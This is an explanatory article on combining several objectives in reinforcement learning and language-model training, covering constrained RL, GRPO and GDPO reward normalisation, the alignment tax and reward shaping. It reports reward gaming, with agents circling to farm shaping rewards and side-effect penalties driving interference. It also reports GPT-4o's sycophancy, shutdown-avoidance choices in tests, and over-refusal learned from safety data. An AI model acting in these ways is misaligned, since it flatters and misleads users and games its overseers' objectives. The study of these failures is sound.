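A weighted sum meets these conditions if all the discount factors are equal. For anyone who accepts the axioms, Pitis's result therefore partly supports the use of weighted sums.

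The agent can avoid the problem by remembering one extra number per objective, its current weight, and multiplying it by that objective's discount factor after each step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. However, the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis suggests gradually reducing their influence, which gives up some consistency but lets people's later preferences count.

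### Reasons to keep rewards separate

Separate rewards can be useful even when a weighted sum would be enough. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. With a single reward, the engineers might learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With separate rewards, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. They could then judge whether the robot had overestimated the risk or given it too much weight.

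Separate rewards can also help people notice a missing objective. In another of Hayes and colleagues' examples, traffic controllers treat pollution in a city as one objective, then see on a map that levels are high around a school. They can then add a separate objective for sensitive areas. But separate rewards don't reveal values that nobody measures.

### Budgets instead of weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit, d, on expected harm instead of a penalty for it. The agent maximises its expected reward, V_R, while keeping its expected harm, V_C, at or below d. This is the constraint method applied to average returns.

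Most algorithms turn the budget back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) gives the usual form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of V_R − λ(V_C − d)

The training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy, using reward minus λ times harm as the reward.
2. Raise λ if harm is above the budget and lower it if harm is below, but never below 0.

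Suppose an agent has three policies and a harm budget of 5.

| Policy | Reward | Harm | Score when λ = 1 | Score when λ = 1.25 | Score when λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If λ is fixed below 1.25, the agent chooses Fast and exceeds the budget, and if λ is fixed above 1.25, it chooses Idle and gets no reward. No fixed λ makes it choose Careful because Careful, like B, lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

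An adjustable multiplier λ moves back and forth across 1.25. If λ changes by a tenth of the gap between harm and budget after each run, it rises by 0.3 after Fast and falls by 0.5 after Idle. In the long run, the agent uses Fast in five of every eight runs, so its average harm is exactly 5 and its average reward is 6.25.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. An average budget may suit pollution that builds up over a year. If no single run may cause more than 5 units of harm, the best choice is Careful, with a reward of 4. The average budget lowers the reward by 3.75 from the unconstrained 10, and the budget for each run lowers it by 6.

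Real training shows similar swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces them to the usual update, which responds only to the accumulated excess of harm over the budget. Its method also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing, which damps the swings and reduces violations during training. In a power plant simulation in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent with a learned multiplier violated temperature limits less than agents with fixed ones, and small fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high levels of violation. Early in training, however, the agent with the learned multiplier followed power demand closely and broke the limits, which matters if the agent is learning on real equipment.

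An agent can also stay within a single overall budget while being very unsafe in a few states, because many safe states can offset them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state, but notes that this can make the swings worse.

Recent results suggest that an agent can stay within a harm budget and still perform well. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) kept average harm within budget in all six settings they tested. In several tasks from the HASARD safety benchmark, their agent earned more reward than the human baseline and caused less harm. But a comparison with people doesn't show how much reward the agent gave up to stay within budget. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same agent without a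 budget and compare the two rewards.

A designer who considers some outcome unacceptable whatever the reward can instead give strict priority to avoiding it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences under which any added chance of a disaster outweighs any gain in reward. No single reward can represent these preferences, but two numbers compared in order can. The first is the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second, used only to choose between equally safe policies, is the expected reward. A budget allows some risk, up to a limit that someone has to choose.

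### How much more data several rewards require

An agent that may have to optimise many weightings of its rewards needs more experience than one with a single fixed reward. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, calculates how much more it needs when the rewards are known but the agent has to learn how its actions change the state. The agent can use a simulator to sample the result of any action in any state. From one set of samples, it must then find a nearly optimal policy for every possible weighted sum of the rewards.

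For m rewards, S states and A actions, the number of simulator queries needed in the worst case grows as

(S × A × H³ ÷ ε²) × min(S, 1 + ln m),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors that don't involve m. Here H is 1/(1 − γ), and ε is the largest loss of return allowed for any weights. The last factor shows the effect of adding rewards.

| Number of rewards | Last factor, with at least eight states |
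|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 |

Earlier guarantees for this setting grew in proportion to m, so going from 1 reward to 100 could require 100 times as much data. Wang's bound is much lower because similar weights have similar optimal returns, so the agent can reuse the same data for many of them. The factor never exceeds the number of states, because with that much data the agent can handle any reward. Wang proves a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

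These results cover only weighted sums, a finite number of states and high accuracy, and they count only simulator queries, not the computing time needed to find the policies. Practical methods can need far more data. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated from experiments that the data its method needs grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of rewards. At that rate, doubling the number of rewards takes 16 times as much data, while in Wang's setting it adds at most about 0.7 to the last factor.

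## Training language models on several rewards at once

Developers often train a language model on several rewards, for example one for correct answers, one for keeping to a length limit and one for following a required format. Most combine the rewards in a weighted sum. But a widely used training method rescales this total before the model learns from it, so each reward's influence on the model doesn't always match the weight the developer set.

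### How group-relative training combines rewards

The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model.
2. Score each answer on every reward and add up the scores.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each answer's total, then divide by the standard deviation of the totals, which measures how spread out they are. The result is the answer's advantage.
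4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that step 3 can discard information when there are several rewards. Suppose the group has two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same, and the model gets an equally strong signal whether the better answer earned one more reward or two.

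Their alternative, GDPO, applies step 3 to each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final rescaling across the whole batch of questions keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

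With two answers to a question, GRPO still ranks them correctly but loses how much the question should count relative to others in the batch. GDPO doesn't recover every distinction either. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so each has a total of 1. The two rewards are exact opposites in this group, so with equal weights their normalised values cancel and every answer gets an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues describe this case but write that GDPO would give the answers non-zero advantages.

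### Tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and one for the right call. On a standard tool-use test, averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Like GDPO, this version gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, but the smaller model trained with it scored 29.3%, and none of its outputs had the correct format.

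The format reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so correctness could vary six times as much in a plain sum. Normalising the rewards separately also removes this imbalance, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing it.

In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The results on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, were as follows.

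| Model | Correct: start | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, so part of GRPO's loss of accuracy was avoidable. But neither method matched the starting model's accuracy on AIME. On four easier tests, the length limit did little harm to accuracy, and GDPO raised accuracy above the starting model's in ten of twelve comparisons.

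Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming with two rewards, one for passing tests and one for short answers that pass every test. They then added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, adding this reward had these effects.

| Test set | Tests passed: two rewards | Three rewards | Programs with errors: two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
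| Apps | 68.3% | 67.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% | 45.1% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

With one training method, adding a third reward greatly reduced errors but lowered the share of tests passed by up to 3.3 points. With GRPO, adding it raised that share on three of the four sets. Models trained on all three rewards passed almost the same share of tests with either method. Whether the extra reward appeared to help or hurt therefore depended on the training method.

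### Easy rewards and hard ones

In the mathematics runs with the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, because writing less is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. Correctness fell over the same period.

Liu and colleagues found that giving length a smaller weight did little until the weight was very small. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

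A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that on some question a long answer is right 60% of the time but exceeds the length limit, while a short answer is right 20% of the time and stays within it. If the length reward has weight w, the long answer earns 0.6 on average and the short one earns 0.2 + w. The short answer therefore earns more when w is above 0.4, as it is with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the long answer earns more with a weight of 0.25. As with designs on a hollow or straight front, changing the weight has no effect on the choice unless it crosses a threshold.

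Liu and colleagues got better results by making the length reward conditional, so that an answer earns it only if it is also correct.

| Answer | Total with the plain reward | Total with the conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

This means that any single correct answer scores higher than any incorrect one. In the example above, the short answer now gets an average reward of 0.2 × (1 + w), which is the higher average only if w is above 2.

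The conditional reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. Overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the starting model's 85.6%. The GDPO-trained model also beat the starting model on both measures in the other four tests. GRPO gained less from the conditional reward, reaching 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% of answers too long. As expected, reducing the weight on the conditional reward steadily increased the number of long answers.

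The condition has a drawback when the model very rarely earns the hard reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, all of them score zero on both rewards, so the model learns nothing from that question about correctness or brevity.

### The successors to GDPO

GDPO also distorts the weights, in a different way. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, point out that rewards are learned at different speeds, and that normalising them separately magnifies the small differences left in a reward that nearly every answer already earns. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, 8 are correct and 15 are short enough. Under GDPO, being correct is worth 1.9 units of advantage and being short is worth 4. An answer that is correct but too long gets −2.8 and one that is wrong but short gets −0.7, although the two get equal advantages under GRPO. Normalising delay and cost had the same effect, because the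 range of the available designs determined how much a second was worth.

SAW works with either GRPO or GDPO. It weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that nearly every answer earns counts for less. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose SA-MRPO in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. It normalises each reward as GDPO does, then multiplies it by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a share of its possible range and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as that average approaches its maximum.

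*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of the rewards but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, instead of by the standard deviation of the total. In the example with two answers, its formula gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so it does not distinguish the two cases that GDPO was designed to separate. Treating them alike is reasonable if two rewards that rise together partly measure the same thing, but a mistake if they measure separate achievements.

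If the whole batch looks like the group of 16, the methods imply these exchange rates.

| Method | Value of being correct ÷ value of being short |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 |
| CorrGRPO | 1.0 |
| GDPO | 0.5 |
| GDPO with SAW | 1.9 |
| SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 | 2.3 |

The developer gave both rewards equal weight in every row. Changing the method can therefore have the same effect as changing the weights, and a better score may only mean that the new effective weights suit the test.

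Wang and colleagues compared eight versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on four mathematics tests. Among the training methods they compared, DVAO adjusts the training according to the variance of each reward, GD²PO according to conflicts between the rewards' advantages, and Focal according to how close the model is to meeting each criterion.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens | Dominated by |
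|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 2,212 | SA-MRPO |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 | GDPO, DVAO, GD²PO, Focal |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 | none |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 | GDPO |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 | none |
| Focal | 45.3% | 574 | none |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 | none |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 | none |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO and gave shorter answers, so GRPO's result is waste. The five undominated methods differ mostly in how much accuracy they give up for shorter answers, so the table doesn't show that SA-MRPO is better than GDPO for someone who needs short answers. SA-MRPO leads SAW by 2.5 points, but each method's score has a standard deviation of about 2 points between training runs.

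SA-MRPO was the only method to beat the starting model's accuracy, but the test cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. The starting model scored 60% on MATH problems under that limit, while Liu and colleagues measured 93.6% for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size with a 32,000-token limit. Much of what the model learned in training was probably how to finish its answers within the limit.

SA-MRPO also assumes that a reward far below its maximum can still improve. A faulty reward whose maximum no answer can reach would keep a high weight indefinitely. Wang and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to corrupted rewards.

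The studies disagree on whether GDPO beats GRPO. On tool use, Liu and colleagues found GDPO ahead at both model sizes, but He and colleagues found it 1.3 points ahead with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points behind with a 3-billion-parameter one. In CorrGRPO's programming tests, which used seven rewards, the two methods scored within 0.2 points at three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. CorrGRPO beat both methods at every size, and its lead over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points. GDPO's largest leads, of 6 to 9 points, come from mathematics with a length limit, where an easy reward competes directly with a hard one. Developers whose rewards mostly rise together have less reason to expect a gain from GDPO.

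It can be surprising which reward is easy to learn. In He and colleagues' tool-use run, the model began to learn the format only after the correctness reward had levelled off, at about 25 to 30 steps.

A second reward can also protect against the flaws of the first. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without giving them any correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in each word. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on either kind of reward alone eventually scored 0% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. When trained with both rewards, normalised separately, and a penalty on the updates that most reduced variety, it kept about 89% of its best score. With both rewards but no penalty, it degenerated after about 240 steps.

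### The alignment tax

Safety is another objective that developers add to a model that already works. The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses as a result. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

score on general tests before safety training − score on the same tests afterwards.

They cite reports of such losses from 2021 and 2022, including OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reduced the loss in InstructGPT by mixing ordinary text prediction into its training.

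Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two rounds of safety training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested a fix that calculates gradients on a few general tasks and removes the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. Unlike PCGrad, the method for conflicting gradients, it removes that part even when it would help the general tasks.

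| Test | Start | After safety training | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Safety: WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |

The tax was 24 points on following instructions and 2 on general knowledge, while science scores rose by 4, so the average tax depends on which tests are included. The repair recovered 14 of the 24 points but somewhat reduced safety on both safety tests, so on this model it partly traded safety for instruction-following instead of removing the trade-off. With Qwen2.5 7B, the repair recovered almost all of the loss on instructions (51.9 to 64.0, against 64.3 at the start) and slightly raised the StrongReject score, though MMLU fell a little further.

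Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, report that safety training with their method, NSPO, causes almost no loss of general ability. NSPO records the internal signals that general tasks produce in the model and allows only updates that leave the response to those signals nearly unchanged. Llama 3 8B scored 75.4% on the GSM8K maths test before safety training, 62.6% after ordinary preference training on safety data, and 76.4% after NSPO. NSPO also reduced the rate of successful attacks on the HarmBench safety test from 7.5% to 0.2%, a larger reduction than ordinary training achieved.

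The model still lost a little elsewhere, as its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The trade-off also reappeared when Niu and colleagues varied the method's settings. Using more general data protected general ability better but made the model less safe, because safety training could then change the model in fewer directions. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method had little loss to prevent, because ordinary safety training lowered the GSM8K score by only one point.

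Developers can also add the safety objective much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one whose training text was about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well. On questions about situations such as avoiding shutdown, that model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Adding the documents lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by at most 4 points. The models only chose between two written options, and they may behave differently as agents.

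*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) uses the term "tax" more broadly. Chen and Shen measure how far a model's judgements on other values shift together when someone trains or prompts it towards one value, such as security. They count any such shift as a tax, even a welcome one, so their scores can't be compared with lost points on a test.

All the measurements of lost ability here come from open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most of these models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the figures cover only the ability lost to further safety training.

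### Whether helpfulness and safety must conflict

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for a conflict between objectives in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. They trained a Llama 3 model on safety data, helpfulness data or both. They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to harmful requests that were safe, and helpfulness as the win rate in head-to-head comparisons on ordinary requests.

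| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, one after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

In the first three rows, training on either aim alone improved one score and lowered the other. Training on both together beat the starting model and the safety-only model on both scores, so the safety-only model's loss of helpfulness was avoidable. Training on the two aims in sequence instead of together lowered helpfulness by almost 15 points and raised harmlessness by 0.3 points.

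A conflict remained, with joint training at 54.4% and helpfulness-only training at 68.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute it to one-sided prompts. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, the safe answers are mostly refusals, and training on them teaches the model to refuse. Over 30% of the responses to pure safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness mark, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 didn't produce better ones.

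MORA rewrites harmful prompts so that they also include a legitimate request. It keeps the rewritten prompts that draw both safe and unsafe answers from the model, and trains the model to prefer the most helpful safe answer to the least helpful unsafe one. In a run with a different helpfulness dataset, MORA scored 96.5% for harmlessness and 79.1% for helpfulness, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for ordinary joint training on the original prompts.

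This shows that better data can improve both scores at once. It is weaker evidence that one-sided prompts were the cause, because MORA also adds new examples and picks those with the largest gap between good and bad answers. A direct test would be to apply the same selection to an equal number of new one-sided prompts.

The tests also make it fairly easy to score well on both aims, because the harmful and ordinary requests are separate sets. A model that can tell them apart can refuse the first and help with the second. Requests that could be either are harder. Suppose 100 people ask an identically worded question about a dangerous chemical, and 90 have a good reason and 10 intend harm. A model that answers everyone helps the 90 but also assists the 10, and one that refuses everyone does neither. Answering at random half the time helps 45 and assists 5 on average. If those are the only options,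 no training method can help all 90 without assisting the 10. A partial answer that is useful for safe handling but not for causing harm would be another option, and MORA's combined prompts reward answers of that kind.

Better optimisation can improve the trade-off between conflicting aims, though it can't remove the conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that using a weighted sum of losses can miss updates that would improve both aims. Their method, RACO, corrects the combined gradient in favour of the aim that is improving least, but caps each aim's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction calls for 0.3 and 0.7, RACO uses 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety with three model families.

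RACO's convergence theorem limits what such a method can add. Wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero, so ordinary training on that loss could converge there too. When RACO does better with the same weights, it has taken a better path or reached a better stationary point, and the ordinary run had fallen short of the Pareto front.

A model may not have reached the Pareto front even if several methods fail to improve both scores, because those methods may share the same poor data, training order or small model. Taken alone, Huang and colleagues' first three rows would have looked like a front.

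## Cases where an added objective worked against the aim, and how to test for it

Developers who add length or safety rewards want short and safe answers for their own sake, so some loss elsewhere may be acceptable. In other systems, designers add an objective to help or protect the main aim, but it works against that aim. The evidence that the added objective caused the harm is close to proof in small simulations, but has long been disputed in the case of fighter aircraft.

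### Rewards for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). An agent that acts at random almost never reaches a distant goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but in their early experiments set no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles, because on each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

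A simulated soccer agent was meant to win matches, but its designers also rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible instead of playing to win.

In both cases the added reward explains the behaviour, because the agent earned more of it each time it repeated a loop of useless actions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that also went round in circles, but there the fault lay in the game's own score.

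For example, suppose an agent moves through states A, B and C, which are three, two and one steps from the goal. From C, it can enter the goal, which earns 5 and ends the run, or go back to A. The designer adds a reward of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

- Going straight to the goal from A earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 5) = 6.76.
- Circling earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 on the first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.729 times the one before. Circling forever earns 1.9 ÷ (1 − 0.729) = 7.01.

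The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that can't have this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, and let the goal's potential be 0 because the run ends there.

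| Step | Reward for progress | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| One lap from A, discounted | 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0 |

The agent now loses exactly as much reward by stepping back to A as it gained by approaching the goal, so it earns nothing by circling. If it goes straight to the goal, it earns 4.05, the same as it would with no added reward.

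The cancellation works for any route. When the agent enters a state, it gains that state's discounted potential, and when it leaves, it loses the same amount. After T steps, only the terms for the first and last states remain, so the added reward totals γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, or never ends, the total is −Φ(first state). From B, for example, the added reward totals −1 whether the agent circles forever or goes to the goal. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

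Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment, but there is no general guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

The potential of a final state has to be 0. If the designer gives a potential of 10 to a dead end that also ends the run, moving there from C earns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and no later step subtracts the 10. Entering the goal earns 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent would choose the dead end.

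For the soccer agent, a designer could set the potential to 1 while the agent has the ball and 0 otherwise. Winning the ball then earns a reward and losing it cancels that reward, so repeated touches gain nothing. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* likewise contrasts rewarding a walking robot at every step for being in a good state with rewarding it for moving to a better one.

According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, an agent that receives these rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts with the potentials added to its Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. A poor guess can still slow learning, as a misleading helper objective does. The guarantee applies to the best policy and doesn't cover the policy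 an agent has reached if training stops early.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) extends potential-based shaping to agents with several rewards. If each reward has its own potential, every policy's list of returns shifts by the same amounts, so the same policies dominate the same others. But a non-linear rule for choosing among policies can still make a different choice after the shift. Suppose the rule selects the policy with the highest minimum return, and three policies return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), so it selects (4, 4). If the added rewards lower every first return by 5, the returns become (5, 0), (−1, 4) and (−5, 10), and the rule selects the policy that originally returned (10, 0). The designer should therefore apply the rule to the original rewards.

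### Penalties for side effects

Designers also add objectives to prevent harm. One is a penalty for changing the surroundings, meant to protect things the reward doesn't cover, such as a vase in the path of a robot carrying boxes. The penalty measures how far the present state of the world differs from a baseline state, and the choice of baseline can create new problems.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines for the penalty in small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from interfering, but it led the agent to block someone else's harmless action.

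One fix is to compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had never acted. This protects the sushi from the agent, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase on the belt will break at the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns 10. The agent loses 1 for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If eight steps remain, leaving the vase in safety earns 10 − 8 = 2, while putting it back, so that it breaks two steps later, earns 10 − 2 = 8.

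Krakovna and colleagues got better results with a baseline that moves forward with the agent. At each step, the penalty compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing at that step only.

| Baseline | Sushi | Rescued vase |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Agent takes it from the diner | Agent leaves it safe |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent puts it back on the belt |
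| The world if the agent does nothing at this step | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it safe |

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of baseline caused the behaviour, because the researchers changed the baseline and kept everything else the same. They don't show how often such behaviour would arise in a large system, where it may also be much harder to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

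The moving baseline also has a drawback, because it can leave an agent with no reason to undo its effects even when it should. Suppose an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The vase will now break if the agent does nothing, so the breakage becomes part of the baseline. A penalty that includes effects far enough in the future can penalise the agent for opening the door, but the agent still gains nothing by shutting it. In later work (2020), Krakovna and colleagues instead rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They still needed a baseline to stop agents from interfering with events that would have made some of those tasks impossible anyway.

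### User feedback in ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals that measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

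OpenAI gave no formula for how it combines rewards. In methods that divide the total reward by its standard deviation, such as GRPO, an added reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 1 within a group of answers, and the developer adds an unrelated reward that varies just as much. The standard deviation of the total rises to 1.41, so a one-point lead on the main reward counts as 0.71 after rescaling instead of 1.

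OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the feedback reward, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation.

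Changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main reward, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.6 points in the flattering answer's favour. The honest answer still leads by 0.4 points with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training favours it.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. Agreeable answers could therefore raise both the reward and the trial result. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals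 from users.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed every change at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

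### One fighter for three services

The F-35 Joint Strike Fighter shows the same difficulty in a system that nobody can retrain. To save money, the Department of Defense combined the new fighter programmes of the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps into one, so the design had to satisfy all three services. The Air Force wanted a light, low-cost aircraft, the Navy a long-range one that could operate from carriers, and the Marines one that could land vertically.

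These requirements conflict. In earlier joint proposals, making an Air Force fighter compatible with a carrier version typically added 2,000 to 3,000 pounds to its empty weight, because landing on a carrier takes a stronger airframe and landing gear. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study the Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND, examined whether the savings from sharing a design outweigh such drawbacks.

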